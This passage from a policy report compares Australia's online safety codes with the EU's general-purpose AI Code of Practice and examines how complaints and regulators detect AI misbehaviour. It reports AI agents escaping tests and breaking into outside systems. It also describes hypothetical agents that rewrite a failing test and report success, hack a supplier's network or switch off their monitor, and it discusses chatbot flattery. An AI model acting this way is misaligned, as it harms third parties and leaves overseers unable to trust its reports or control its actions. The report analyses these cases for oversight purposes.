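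eSafety (2026) first enforced the 2026 code in May, two months after it took effect. It ordered an Argentina-based service with nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month to introduce age checks within 14 days. The company, which had ignored earlier attempts to contact it, then blocked Australians from that service and two associated ones. In June eSafety gave a similar direction to another company, which promised to comply.

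eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia* reports that the seven most widely used nudify services in the country had by then withdrawn or taken steps to comply. That count appears to include the company that had only promised to act, and it doesn't show how many users moved to smaller sites. These are still substantial results against foreign companies, at least one of which had not answered the regulator's messages.

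They were also fairly easy cases. Both directions under the 2026 code were about missing age checks, and anyone can open a nudify website and see whether it checks ages. Neither direction tested the duty to prevent restricted output, where a breach would be harder to prove. The large technology companies whose associations drafted the code also gave up little by agreeing to strict rules for nudify sites.

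An age check was an odd remedy for nudify services, which Inman Grant said had "absolutely no positive use case". A site that checks ages can satisfy the code while adults use it to make fake nudes of other adults without their consent. Parliament had to deal with that separately. Powers to order the removal and blocking of nudify services had taken effect by December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

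Candy, a large service offering pornographic AI companions, may be a harder test. At the end of November eSafety was assessing whether it complied with the codes and standards. HeadTopics' *eSafety Assesses Candy AI Porn Site Over Age Verification Compliance* reports that the site doesn't check ages on a first visit, though it requires an account to chat and payment for most pornographic features. Its parent company, EverAI, says it verifies ages before users reach restricted material, and that eSafety hadn't contacted it. To settle the dispute, eSafety will need to find out what users can see before the check.

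### How much would carry over to AI agents?

The codes deal with content that a person can usually recognise on sight. A moderator who reads a message urging a child to starve herself doesn't need to know much else. It is harder to judge the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as running software or sending emails. A command that deletes a company's database looks the same whether the owner asked for it or the agent decided on it alone. To tell whether the agent did something wrong, an investigator would need its instructions, its permissions and a record of what it did beforehand.

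The rules are also written as if the danger begins with the user. Age checks identify people who shouldn't have the material, and the 2024 standard requires companies to disrupt "attempts by end-users" to obtain it. If an accountant asks an agent to collect invoices and it breaks into a supplier's network to get them, checking the accountant's age or identity would not prevent the break-in. The standard does require companies to reduce "unintentional use" of their models, but only for child exploitation and pro-terror material.

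Some of the codes' requirements would still be useful. A code could require a frontier developer to test an agent regularly for break-ins, fix what it finds, and assess each major change before release. The choice in the 2026 code might also suit some dangerous abilities. A developer could either prevent a model from writing software for cyberattacks or restrict that ability to security professionals whose identity the developer has checked. That would address deliberate misuse but would do little about an agent that exceeds its instructions while working for an honest user.

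Australia's new law covers a little more than recognisable content. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* describes an amendment, added by the House of Representatives, that requires services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence. A chatbot could do this without sending any objectionable message, so a regulator would have to judge a pattern across many conversations, which is closer to judging an agent.

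The rules' scope is a bigger obstacle. They apply to services only so far as companies provide them to users in Australia, which leaves out a model that a developer is still testing in its own laboratory overseas. Withdrawal of a service from Australia, one of the main results of enforcement so far, would also protect fewer people. When a nudify company blocks Australian users, students can no longer easily use its website to make images of their classmates, but an agent running in another country could still break into an Australian hospital's network even if its developer had no Australian customers.

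## How does the European code for general-purpose AI work?

Unlike a registered Australian code, the GPAI Code is voluntary. The binding duties are in the AI Act and apply whether or not a company signs the Code. Signing gives a company a fairly predictable way to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses must find its own way.

### How the Act and the Code fit together

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, which roughly means any company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy,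 and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. As passed in 2024, the Act presumed that a model had such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the general threshold. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

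These duties are broad. Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests a provider must run or how much risk is too much, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply the detail. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, and a board of representatives from the member states assess whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55. They must publish their conclusion, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

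A provider can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard replaces it. Following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025, suggests that general validity might let the Commission impose a code on companies that never signed it. The Code was still voluntary in October 2026.

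The Act required a code to be ready by 2 May 2025. If a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission "may provide" common rules of its own, in the wording that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Like Australia's similar backstop, this leaves the authority free not to act.

Failed talks would have hurt the developers more than in Australia, however. Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025 whether or not a code existed, so without one the companies would still have had duties, but vague ones. That should have made delay less attractive, though a developer could still gain something by waiting. The Commission couldn't enforce the duties for another year, and models already on the market had a further year after that, as IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) notes.

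The drafters missed the May deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing (EPRS, 2025), and the Commission published the Code on 10 July, ten weeks late. It confirmed that the Code was adequate on 1 August, one day before it could have started writing common rules. The 2 August date probably sped up the work, but it's harder to credit the threat of common rules in particular, because the duties themselves started that day and companies wanted to know how to meet them.

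### Who wrote the Code, and what changed

The Commission chose independent experts to draft the code, whereas industry associations write Australia's codes. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, led four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced systems, chaired a group on reducing risks. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, copyright holders, researchers and campaign groups, joined the process in September 2024. They commented on drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the chairs also held separate workshops with the developers.

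The provision on discrimination, for example, became weaker during drafting. The first two drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks that signatories had to assess. The March draft moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected. The final text partly reversed the change. It still leaves discrimination off the compulsory list, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, though they can conclude that their model poses none.

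The rules on outside testing, by contrast, became stricter. Around the time of the second draft, campaign groups were still asking for mandatory external assessments, while developers often preferred to assess themselves, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*. The March draft required external assessment before release, except for models comparable to ones already found safe and for developers that had tried and failed to find a qualified assessor. The final Code kept the requirement and both exceptions.

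The Code's structure also became more flexible for companies. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* argued for separate codes on intellectual property, transparency and risk, so that a dispute over one subject wouldn't delay the others. The final version has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a company can sign one without signing the others.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in 2025 that the process had favoured the largest developers, most of them American. They objected particularly to the separate workshops, because most other participants had much less direct access to the chairs. Their objection about access is reasonable, though the workshops also gave the drafters a chance to learn what was feasible.

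It is harder to establish whether the developers weakened the text. The treatment of discrimination is consistent with this, but the drafters could also defend it using the Act's definition, since small and simple models can discriminate too, so the risk is arguably not specific to high-impact capabilities. The requirement for outside testing became stronger, against the preference of many developers. The chairs said they postponed the third draft to reflect participants' comments and make the text legally robust, but that doesn't show whose comments counted most.

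The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large American technology companies, complained that the final Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", IPWatchdog reported. A lobby group would probably say this about any code that gave it less than it wanted, so the complaint is weak evidence that lobbying failed.

### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

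The Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and it matters most for frontier developers. Its ten commitments broadly follow a model from planning to use.

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risks. It sends the Framework to the AI Office and reviews it at least once a year. Several frontier developers had already published similar policies voluntarily, so this commitment opened an existing practice to scrutiny by a public authority.

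**Identifying risks.** Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer must also search for other systemic risks and write scenarios of how each could cause harm. It then studies the risks by testing the model, estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be, and monitoring the model after release. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of risks includes these four risks and threats to fundamental rights.

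**Deciding what is acceptable.** The signatory divides each of the four main risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The signatory then explains which risks it will accept, leaving a safety margin in case its tests understate the danger. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

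An invented example shows how much this leaves to the developer. Suppose a company fears that its new model could break into corporate networks. It builds an imitation network and decides that a model reaches the tier if it breaks in without human help in 50% of attempts. It adds a safety margin of 10 percentage points, so a model that succeeds 45% of the time counts as having reached the tier. A competitor that sets its tier at 70%, with the same margin, could classify an identical model as below the tier and release it with fewer safeguards.

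The Code doesn't specify whether the threshold should be 50% or 70%, or how hard the imitation network should be to break into. Both companies would have to justify their choices, and the AI Office could reject a poor justification. But the developer proposes the threshold, designs the test and usually runs it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that giving providers so much discretion in standards and codes could weaken the constraints on AI agents, although they also credit the Code with extensive demands on misuse and cybersecurity.

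To reduce a model's risks, a signatory might remove dangerous material from the training data, teach the model to refuse some requests, monitor how people use it, or release it to a few customers first. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, from thieves and disloyal employees. The signatory chooses the measures itself and explains why they are sufficient. Before releasing the model, it normally sends the AI Office a Model Report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead.

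**External evaluation.** Qualified evaluators from outside the company must also test the model, unless it counts as comparably safe or the company searched for evaluators and found none. A company that says its search failed has to show that it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days. This makes it harder to fail on purpose, but a company can still cite a real shortage of evaluators.

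**Responsibility.** The signatory must allocate four roles, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, these are the people who supervise the company's risk management, the managers who run it, the specialists who help and monitor those managers, and the people who check that the system works. The company must give them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The White House Accord's internal teams, auditor and board committee do similar work. The Commission's report came more than a year after the Code was finished and adds a detailed checklist for allocating the roles, so even this fairly conventional rule needed further explanation.

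**Incident reports.** The signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
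| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These are among the Code's most precise rules, and an official can check compliance by comparing dates, provided the company admits when it first knew about the incident.

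The chapter is therefore mostly a set of process requirements. It has no rule that a model must never break into a stranger's computer. If a model does so, the developer must report a serious incident and may have to reconsider its assessment, but whether the developer broke the Code depends on how well it had tested and protected the model. The rule on acceptable risk comes closest to a behavioural requirement, because a developer that releases a model whose risk exceeds the developer's own stated limit has plainly broken a commitment. This gives developers some reason to state limits they don't expect to reach.

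### Who signed, and what refusal costs

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab 48. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in July 2025, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign that month, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

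Refusing to sign the code carries no penalty in itself. Under *Article 55*, a provider of a model with systemic risk that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta would need to explain its whole system to the Commission and defend it without citing a text the Commission has already accepted. Meta might also attract closer scrutiny, as *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warned before anyone had signed.

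Signatories could expect more help. In the first year the AI Office promised to work closely with providers, "in particular those who adhere" to the Code, as EUbusiness reported. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, according to its online text of *Article 101*. This could favour a company that tried to keep its commitments, but it could also count against one that signed and then ignored them, because the text doesn't say that commitments must reduce the fine.

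Signing the code didn't guarantee compliance with the rest of the Act. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI and Google had still not published the summaries of training data that Article 53 requires, although both had signed. xAI had not published them either. The researchers could find only five summaries to assess. Four passed, including those for small open models from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project, so small teams were evidently able to do the work. The large companies could not be fined until August, which may explain the missing summaries better than the difficulty of the work does.

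### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now proceed in stages. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 it can require a company to correct its practices or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. (Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1% for ignoring a request for information, but the official text of Article 101 applies the 3% maximum there too.)

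The power to test models looks very strong as written. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's weights, source code and as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. A company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before any fine.

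So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the requests on 1 September, but press reports of his remarks do not include a sending date. Mätzler is probably right, because his firm represents providers and he quotes the title of the requests. The later date was the Saturday of the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted on LinkedIn about her readiness to enforce the Act, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

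One set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and the missing summaries of training data. Regnier said that more than 30 companies had received requests across the two sets, but Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the copyright set alone. The Commission didn't name the companies. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models, and Arab 48 reports that some were Chinese.

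It is also unclear how binding the Commission's request was. The letters were headed "Simple request for information", and Regnier cited their simple nature as a reason for not naming the recipients, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. The phrase has a definite meaning elsewhere in the Act. When the AI Office supervises an AI system rather than a model, it can send a simple request, which the company may ignore, or issue a formal decision. A company that does answer a simple request can be fined for a misleading reply.

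Article 91, which governs requests about models, makes no such distinction. The European Commission's online text of *Article 91* says that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. On that wording, a developer that ignored a letter from the Commission would risk a fine, whatever the letter's heading said. A court might disagree if the Commission had led companies to think that a reply was optional, so the Commission would be safer issuing a formal decision if it expected resistance.

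In July, before the Commission could impose fines, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Officials didn't say how long before, so it is hard to know whether the companies met the Code's five-day deadline or thought it applied to a model in testing.

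In October the Commission wrote to both companies about the incidents. It also consulted its scientific panel, a group of 60 experts that includes Bengio and can itself ask the Commission to send a request. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked the companies for more detail. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Although the models' behaviour prompted the questions, many of them concerned the developers' procedures.

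Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Formal proceedings are the step that can lead to a fine. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any such case may depend on whether the Act covers a model that the developer hasn't released. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the companies had failed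 to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

If the Act applies only once a model has escaped, as the official holds, the Commission can punish a developer for the damage but may struggle to enforce precautions during the test, when they would have been most useful. The argument about risk assessment avoids this problem, but the Commission would have to show that a duty to assess risks already applied inside the laboratory, despite the Act's exemptions for research.

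## How does enforcement by complaint work, and what does it miss?

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves told the European Commission about their models' break-ins. A regulator can't rely on companies to do that, so Australia and the EU also let outsiders report suspected breaches. Complaints work fairly well when a person sees the harm, knows which company caused it and wants it to stop. Many kinds of AI misbehaviour fail at least one of those conditions.

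### A complaint about a chatbot in Australia

Suppose a father finds a sexual role-play with a companion chatbot on his 14-year-old daughter's phone. He would normally start with the company, since the 2026 code requires AI services to give users a clear way to report problems. Under section 139 of the Online Safety Act, a code that sets procedures for complaints about illegal or age-restricted material on such a service must also cover referrals to the eSafety Commissioner when complainants are dissatisfied with the company's response.

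Section 40 also lets him complain to the Commissioner directly. He needs "reason to believe" that the company has breached a code or standard, but he doesn't have to show that anyone suffered harm. A competitor could use the same section. The main limit is that only residents of Australia, companies active there, and Australian governments can complain under section 41. A researcher living in London who found the same flaw could not. If the father doesn't go to the company first, the Commissioner may refuse to investigate a matter that the father could have raised under the code's own procedure.

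Section 42 allows the Commissioner to investigate if she thinks it "desirable", but she has no duty to. She doesn't need a complaint, so she could still act on the London researcher's evidence. The father shouldn't expect a ruling on his daughter's conversation. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), a collection of briefing papers for a parliamentary hearing, says that complaints about the codes can inform an investigation or reveal a wider problem with a service, but that eSafety can't use the codes to resolve individual cases.

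If the investigation finds a breach, the next step depends on which rule the company broke. A missing age check would breach the 2026 code. The Commissioner could then issue a formal warning or direct the company in writing to comply, and the company would be liable to a penalty only if it disobeyed the direction. Continuing a sexual role-play with a user who had said she was 14 might show a breach of the 2024 standard, and breaching that standard makes the company liable to a penalty straight away. The Commissioner could still issue a warning instead, as she did with the UK-based nudify company.

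Once a penalty is possible, she can ask a court to impose it, or she can issue an infringement notice, which demands a smaller payment without a trial. She can also seek an injunction or accept a promise that a court can enforce. The most drastic sanction is a Federal Court order to stop providing the service, which requires that the company has contravened a civil penalty provision at least twice in 12 months and that the service poses a significant risk to the community as a result. On the Act's wording, breaching a code counts as such a contravention only when the company has disobeyed a direction to comply, although eSafety gives a breach of a code as an example without mentioning a direction.

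A finding can also have consequences outside court. In August 2025 eSafety formally warned the Portuguese company behind OmeTV, an app that connects strangers by video, because the app lacked features to stop adults from contacting children. eSafety then wrote to Apple and Google about their duties under the app store code. Both removed OmeTV from their stores, and its owner later suspended access from Australia.

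### Which breach carries A$49.5 million?

The Act, as the Parliament of Australia had amended it by December 2024, sets the same maximum penalty of 30,000 penalty units for breaching a standard and for disobeying a direction to comply with a code. A penalty unit is an amount of money that the government adjusts for inflation. It was worth A$330 from 7 November 2024, according to the Australian Financial Security Authority's table *Penalty units*, so the maximum came to A$9.9 million. Published accounts also give a maximum of A$49.5 million, but the two figures are not penalties for different breaches.

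That is the maximum for an individual. Australia's general law on civil penalties allows a court to fine a company up to five times as much, or A$49.5 million, for either breach. The penalty unit rose to A$364 on 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026). If Parliament has not changed the number of units, the maximums for later breaches are A$10.92 million for an individual and A$54.6 million for a company.

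A company that breaches a code can wait until the regulator directs it to comply, then obey and pay nothing, however long the breach lasted. It therefore has little financial reason to comply before the regulator notices, which makes the likelihood of a complaint more important.

Court action can also be slow. Under a separate reporting power, eSafety gave X Corp an infringement notice for A$610,500 over its response to questions about child sexual abuse material. X Corp didn't pay, and eSafety began court proceedings in December 2023. The proceedings were still going on in January 2026, although X Corp had by then lost its own challenge and an appeal.

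The Digital Duty of Care will also let Australians sue platforms, alone or in groups, for breaching the duty, Goel (2026) reports in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*. eSafety will still handle some complaints, and the government may later appoint an ombudsman, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. The father in the example could then seek compensation without depending on the regulator's priorities, but he would have to find evidence and probably a lawyer.

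### Who can report a breach under the AI Act

The EU has several channels, and the people who can use them differ:

| Channel | Who can use it | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Article 85 | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act | A national authority must take the complaint into account when it checks AI systems on the market |
| Article 89 | "Downstream providers", companies that build a model into their own AI systems | The AI Office can use its powers over the model's developer |
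| Article 90 | The Commission's scientific panel | The Commission can use the same powers, after informing the board of member states |
| Article 87 | People who learn of a breach through their work | The authority follows up the report, and EU law protects the person against retaliation |

Article 85 is the most open and, unlike Australia's section 40, has no residence requirement. But complaints under it go to national authorities, while Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If a German user discovered that a developer had ignored a serious risk in its model, the German authority could ask the Commission to act, but the user could not require the authority to ask or the Commission to act.

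Companies that build on a model have a more direct route. Under Article 89, their complaint must identify the developer's point of contact, the facts, the provisions concerned, and the reasons for suspecting an infringement. A company with engineers and lawyers can meet these requirements, and it may have thousands of records of the model's behaviour, which no single user could collect. But it depends on the developer for access to the model, and might prefer to raise the problem privately rather than make a formal accusation.

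The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" without alleging a breach. It can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for having systemic risk. This is useful for dangers that the rules' drafters didn't anticipate. But the panel's members still need evidence, and they don't work inside the companies.

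In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online channel for reports from employees, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects current employees, former staff and contractors, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. It may not help an engineer in San Francisco much, because she would probably have to fight a dismissal under American law.

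### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, is the best-known defence of relying on complaints. It describes two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work to look for violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it creates procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge the agency's decisions, and steps in when they do.

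McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress had good reasons to prefer alarms, which rely on complaints, to patrols. Critics had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it did so little patrolling. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that troubles nobody, and still misses violations outside its sample. With alarms, citizens and interest groups do much of the monitoring, and Congress can concentrate on the cases they care about. Complaints can also clarify a vague law by showing how it applies to particular situations. McCubbins and Schwartz conceded that alarms tend to serve individuals and organised groups better than the general public.

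Much of this carries over to AI. Millions of users see far more of a chatbot's output than a regulator's staff could, and they know things the staff don't, such as whether the user was a child. But Congress was watching agencies, and someone affected by an agency's decision usually knew about it. A complaint about an AI model reaches a regulator only if someone notices the harm, traces it to a company, and has a reason to report it.

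Some invented numbers show how these conditions combine. Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000 sexual replies to children in breach of a rule. In 40% of cases the child or a parent notices and thinks it harmful. Half of those people can identify the company and still have evidence. One in ten of that group complains to the regulator. The expected number of complaints is:

1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 20

The regulator hears about only 2% of the breaches, but that might be enough, because 20 complaints about the same chatbot should justify an investigation that could uncover the rest. Enforcement works much less well if any one of the three rates is very low. If people noticed only 1% of the breaches, the expected number of complaints would fall from 20 to 0.5, even with the other two rates unchanged.

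The chance of a complaint also depends on the number of breaches. If each breach has a 2% chance of leading to a complaint, independently of the others, the chance of at least one complaint from *n* breaches is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is almost 100% for 1,000 breaches but only about 10% for five. Complaints are therefore much more likely to expose a common fault in a popular product than a rare fault, though in frontier models the rare fault could be more dangerous.

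### What Australians report, and what happens next

Australians complain to eSafety in large numbers. The following totals run from the 2021–22 financial year to the end of December 2025, and come from eSafety's *LOG 183 Document Set* (2026), its answer to a freedom of information request:

| Subject | Complaints received | Complaints that met the legal threshold | Formal removal notices | Informal requests to services |
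|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying of children | 11,573 | 4,945 | 3 | 2,618 |
| Intimate images shared without consent | 32,133 | 25,239 | 22 | 10,237 |
| Abuse of adults | 14,370 | 640 | 22 | 1,423 |
| Illegal or restricted content | 66,833 | not given | 74 | 3,590 |

Altogether that is about 125,000 complaints and 121 removal notices, or roughly one notice for every thousand complaints. This ratio understates how much material is removed, because eSafety usually asks informally first. In the second half of 2025 it sent services 567 informal requests about intimate images, and 75% led to removal although the law didn't require the services to comply. More worryingly, fewer than 5% of complaints about abuse of adults met the legal threshold. Many concerned material that was merely defamatory, but somebody still had to read them.

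These complaints mostly ask eSafety to deal with particular material. The totals don't separately count complaints under section 40 that a company has breached a code or standard, so they can't show how often such complaints lead to enforcement. As of 20 January 2026, eSafety had seven open investigations into compliance with the codes and standards, and had issued two formal warnings under the standards. Its enforcement team also chooses targets by risk rather than just waiting for complaints, giving priority to services such as nudify sites and app stores.

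eSafety's investigation of Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows why complaints alone might not have been enough. eSafety received 18 complaints about Grok between late November 2025 and mid-January 2026 through its scheme for illegal and restricted content. Where complainants supplied links, staff found nothing that met the threshold for illegal material. Three more people complained about intimate images in early January, but two of the images were no longer accessible when staff looked. eSafety still opened an investigation that month into whether people had used Grok to create child sexual exploitation material, citing reports from experts, including the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child safety organisation.

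Users' complaints may have failed, leaving experts to fill the gap, or they may have helped by showing that the problem had reached Australia. Either way, the most useful evidence seems to have come from an organisation that specialises in finding abuse material, not from the people depicted in Grok's images.

Nudify services are a clearer case of harm that seldom reaches the regulator. The UK-based company's services drew roughly 100,000 Australian visits a month, but eSafety received only 55 reports of digitally altered intimate images, from all sources, in the second half of 2025, up from 25 a year earlier. These figures don't give a reporting rate, because a visit doesn't necessarily produce an image and the company blocked Australians in November, but the gap is still very large. A person may never find out that a classmate has made a fake nude of her, and the classmate has no reason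 to report it.

Journalists have also checked for compliance. A week before the 2026 code took effect, Reuters checked the 50 most popular text-based AI products by prompting them for restricted content, reading their policies and asking the companies. It found no apparent steps to comply for 30 of them, according to iTnews' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*. These were not breaches, because the code wasn't yet in force, but the findings gave eSafety a list of products to look into. Under the Digital Duty of Care, eSafety staff will be able to investigate with anonymous accounts, Daily Maverick reports. DIGI, the industry group, objects that this power and others in the law threaten users' privacy.

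### Five ways for an AI model to misbehave

A sexual reply to a child is the easiest of the five cases to enforce by complaint. A parent who sees it will recognise it, can usually tell which app produced it, and has a strong reason to complain. But the parent may never see it, because the child may have deleted the conversation, or may have wanted it and told no one. eSafety learned about the weak age checks at four companion services by questioning the companies, which suggests that complaints miss a good deal even in this case. A saved conversation also wouldn't show whether the company had the adequate systems that the Australian rules require.

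Bias is harder to notice because a single answer seldom reveals it. Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant to rank applicants for a flat, and it tends to place people with foreign names lower. A rejected applicant never sees the ranking, and the landlord doesn't know how the assistant would have ranked the same person under another name. A researcher could find out by submitting hundreds of pairs of applications that differ only in the name. Complaints about bias will probably come from researchers and campaign groups, if they come at all. A complaint would also have to cite a rule. Australia's codes on illegal and age-restricted material don't prohibit this kind of bias, so the applicant would have to rely on discrimination law.

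Complaints miss flattery mainly because users have little reason to report it. If a chatbot tells a man that his plan to open a restaurant is brilliant, he may notice the praise but enjoy it. If the restaurant later fails, he may blame the location or himself. Users do sometimes object, as in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after people complained publicly that it flattered them too much. Many users noticed that flattery at once because it was crude. Subtler flattery could last much longer, and the company might see only high ratings and more frequent use.

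The Australian amendment on chatbots that encourage emotional dependence deals with a similar problem. A child's parents might complain because they can see that she has stopped meeting her friends, but an adult who lives alone may have nobody to notice. McCubbins and Schwartz's idea that affected people will raise the alarm works badly when the harm makes them less likely to want help.

When an AI agent conceals an error in code, people may neither notice the error nor be able to trace it to the agent. For example, a company asks a coding agent to fix its payment software. The agent can't make one test pass, so it rewrites the test and reports success. Four months later, the software charges some customers twice. By then, several engineers and perhaps two other AI models have changed the same code, and the company may not have kept the agent's records. Even if the company finds the altered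 test, it must work out whether the agent concealed the problem or misunderstood the instructions.

The company might also prefer to repair the software quietly, since its customers would learn from a public complaint that it had released faulty code. A company that sells a coding product built on the model can complain to the AI Office under Article 89, but one that only uses another company's coding assistant isn't a downstream provider and has only the general route under Article 85. A supplier of coding tools with thousands of customers could be a much better source of complaints than any one of them, because it could compare their records and notice that the same model kept rewriting tests. It would need its customers' permission to look, and it would have to be willing to accuse a company whose model its product depends on.

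Misconduct inside the developer's own systems may have no outside witness. Suppose a model helping with research at a frontier developer switches off a program that monitors it, then finishes its task normally. No customer has lost anything, and no user has seen an offensive reply. Only the developer's staff and anyone it has allowed to inspect its records could report the incident. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, had a victim outside OpenAI.

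The staff can trace the behaviour more easily than any outsider, if they notice it, but they may not report it. An engineer worried enough to contact the AI Office may also fear for her job, be loyal to her colleagues, or own shares that would lose value if regulators delayed a release. She might reasonably believe that her managers are already fixing the problem. She may also be unsure whether anyone has broken a rule, because people dispute how far the AI Act applies to models that a developer hasn't released. In Australia, section 40 would give her no right to complain if she lived in California, and the codes wouldn't cover a model that Australians couldn't yet use.

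## What is the record of negotiated rules in other industries?

Over decades, negotiated rules in other industries have worked poorly where nobody outside the industry checked on the companies, and better where a regulator could inspect and fine them. When only an AI developer's own staff can see a breach, a rule works only if the company follows it without outside pressure.

### Speed and lawsuits at the US Environmental Protection Agency

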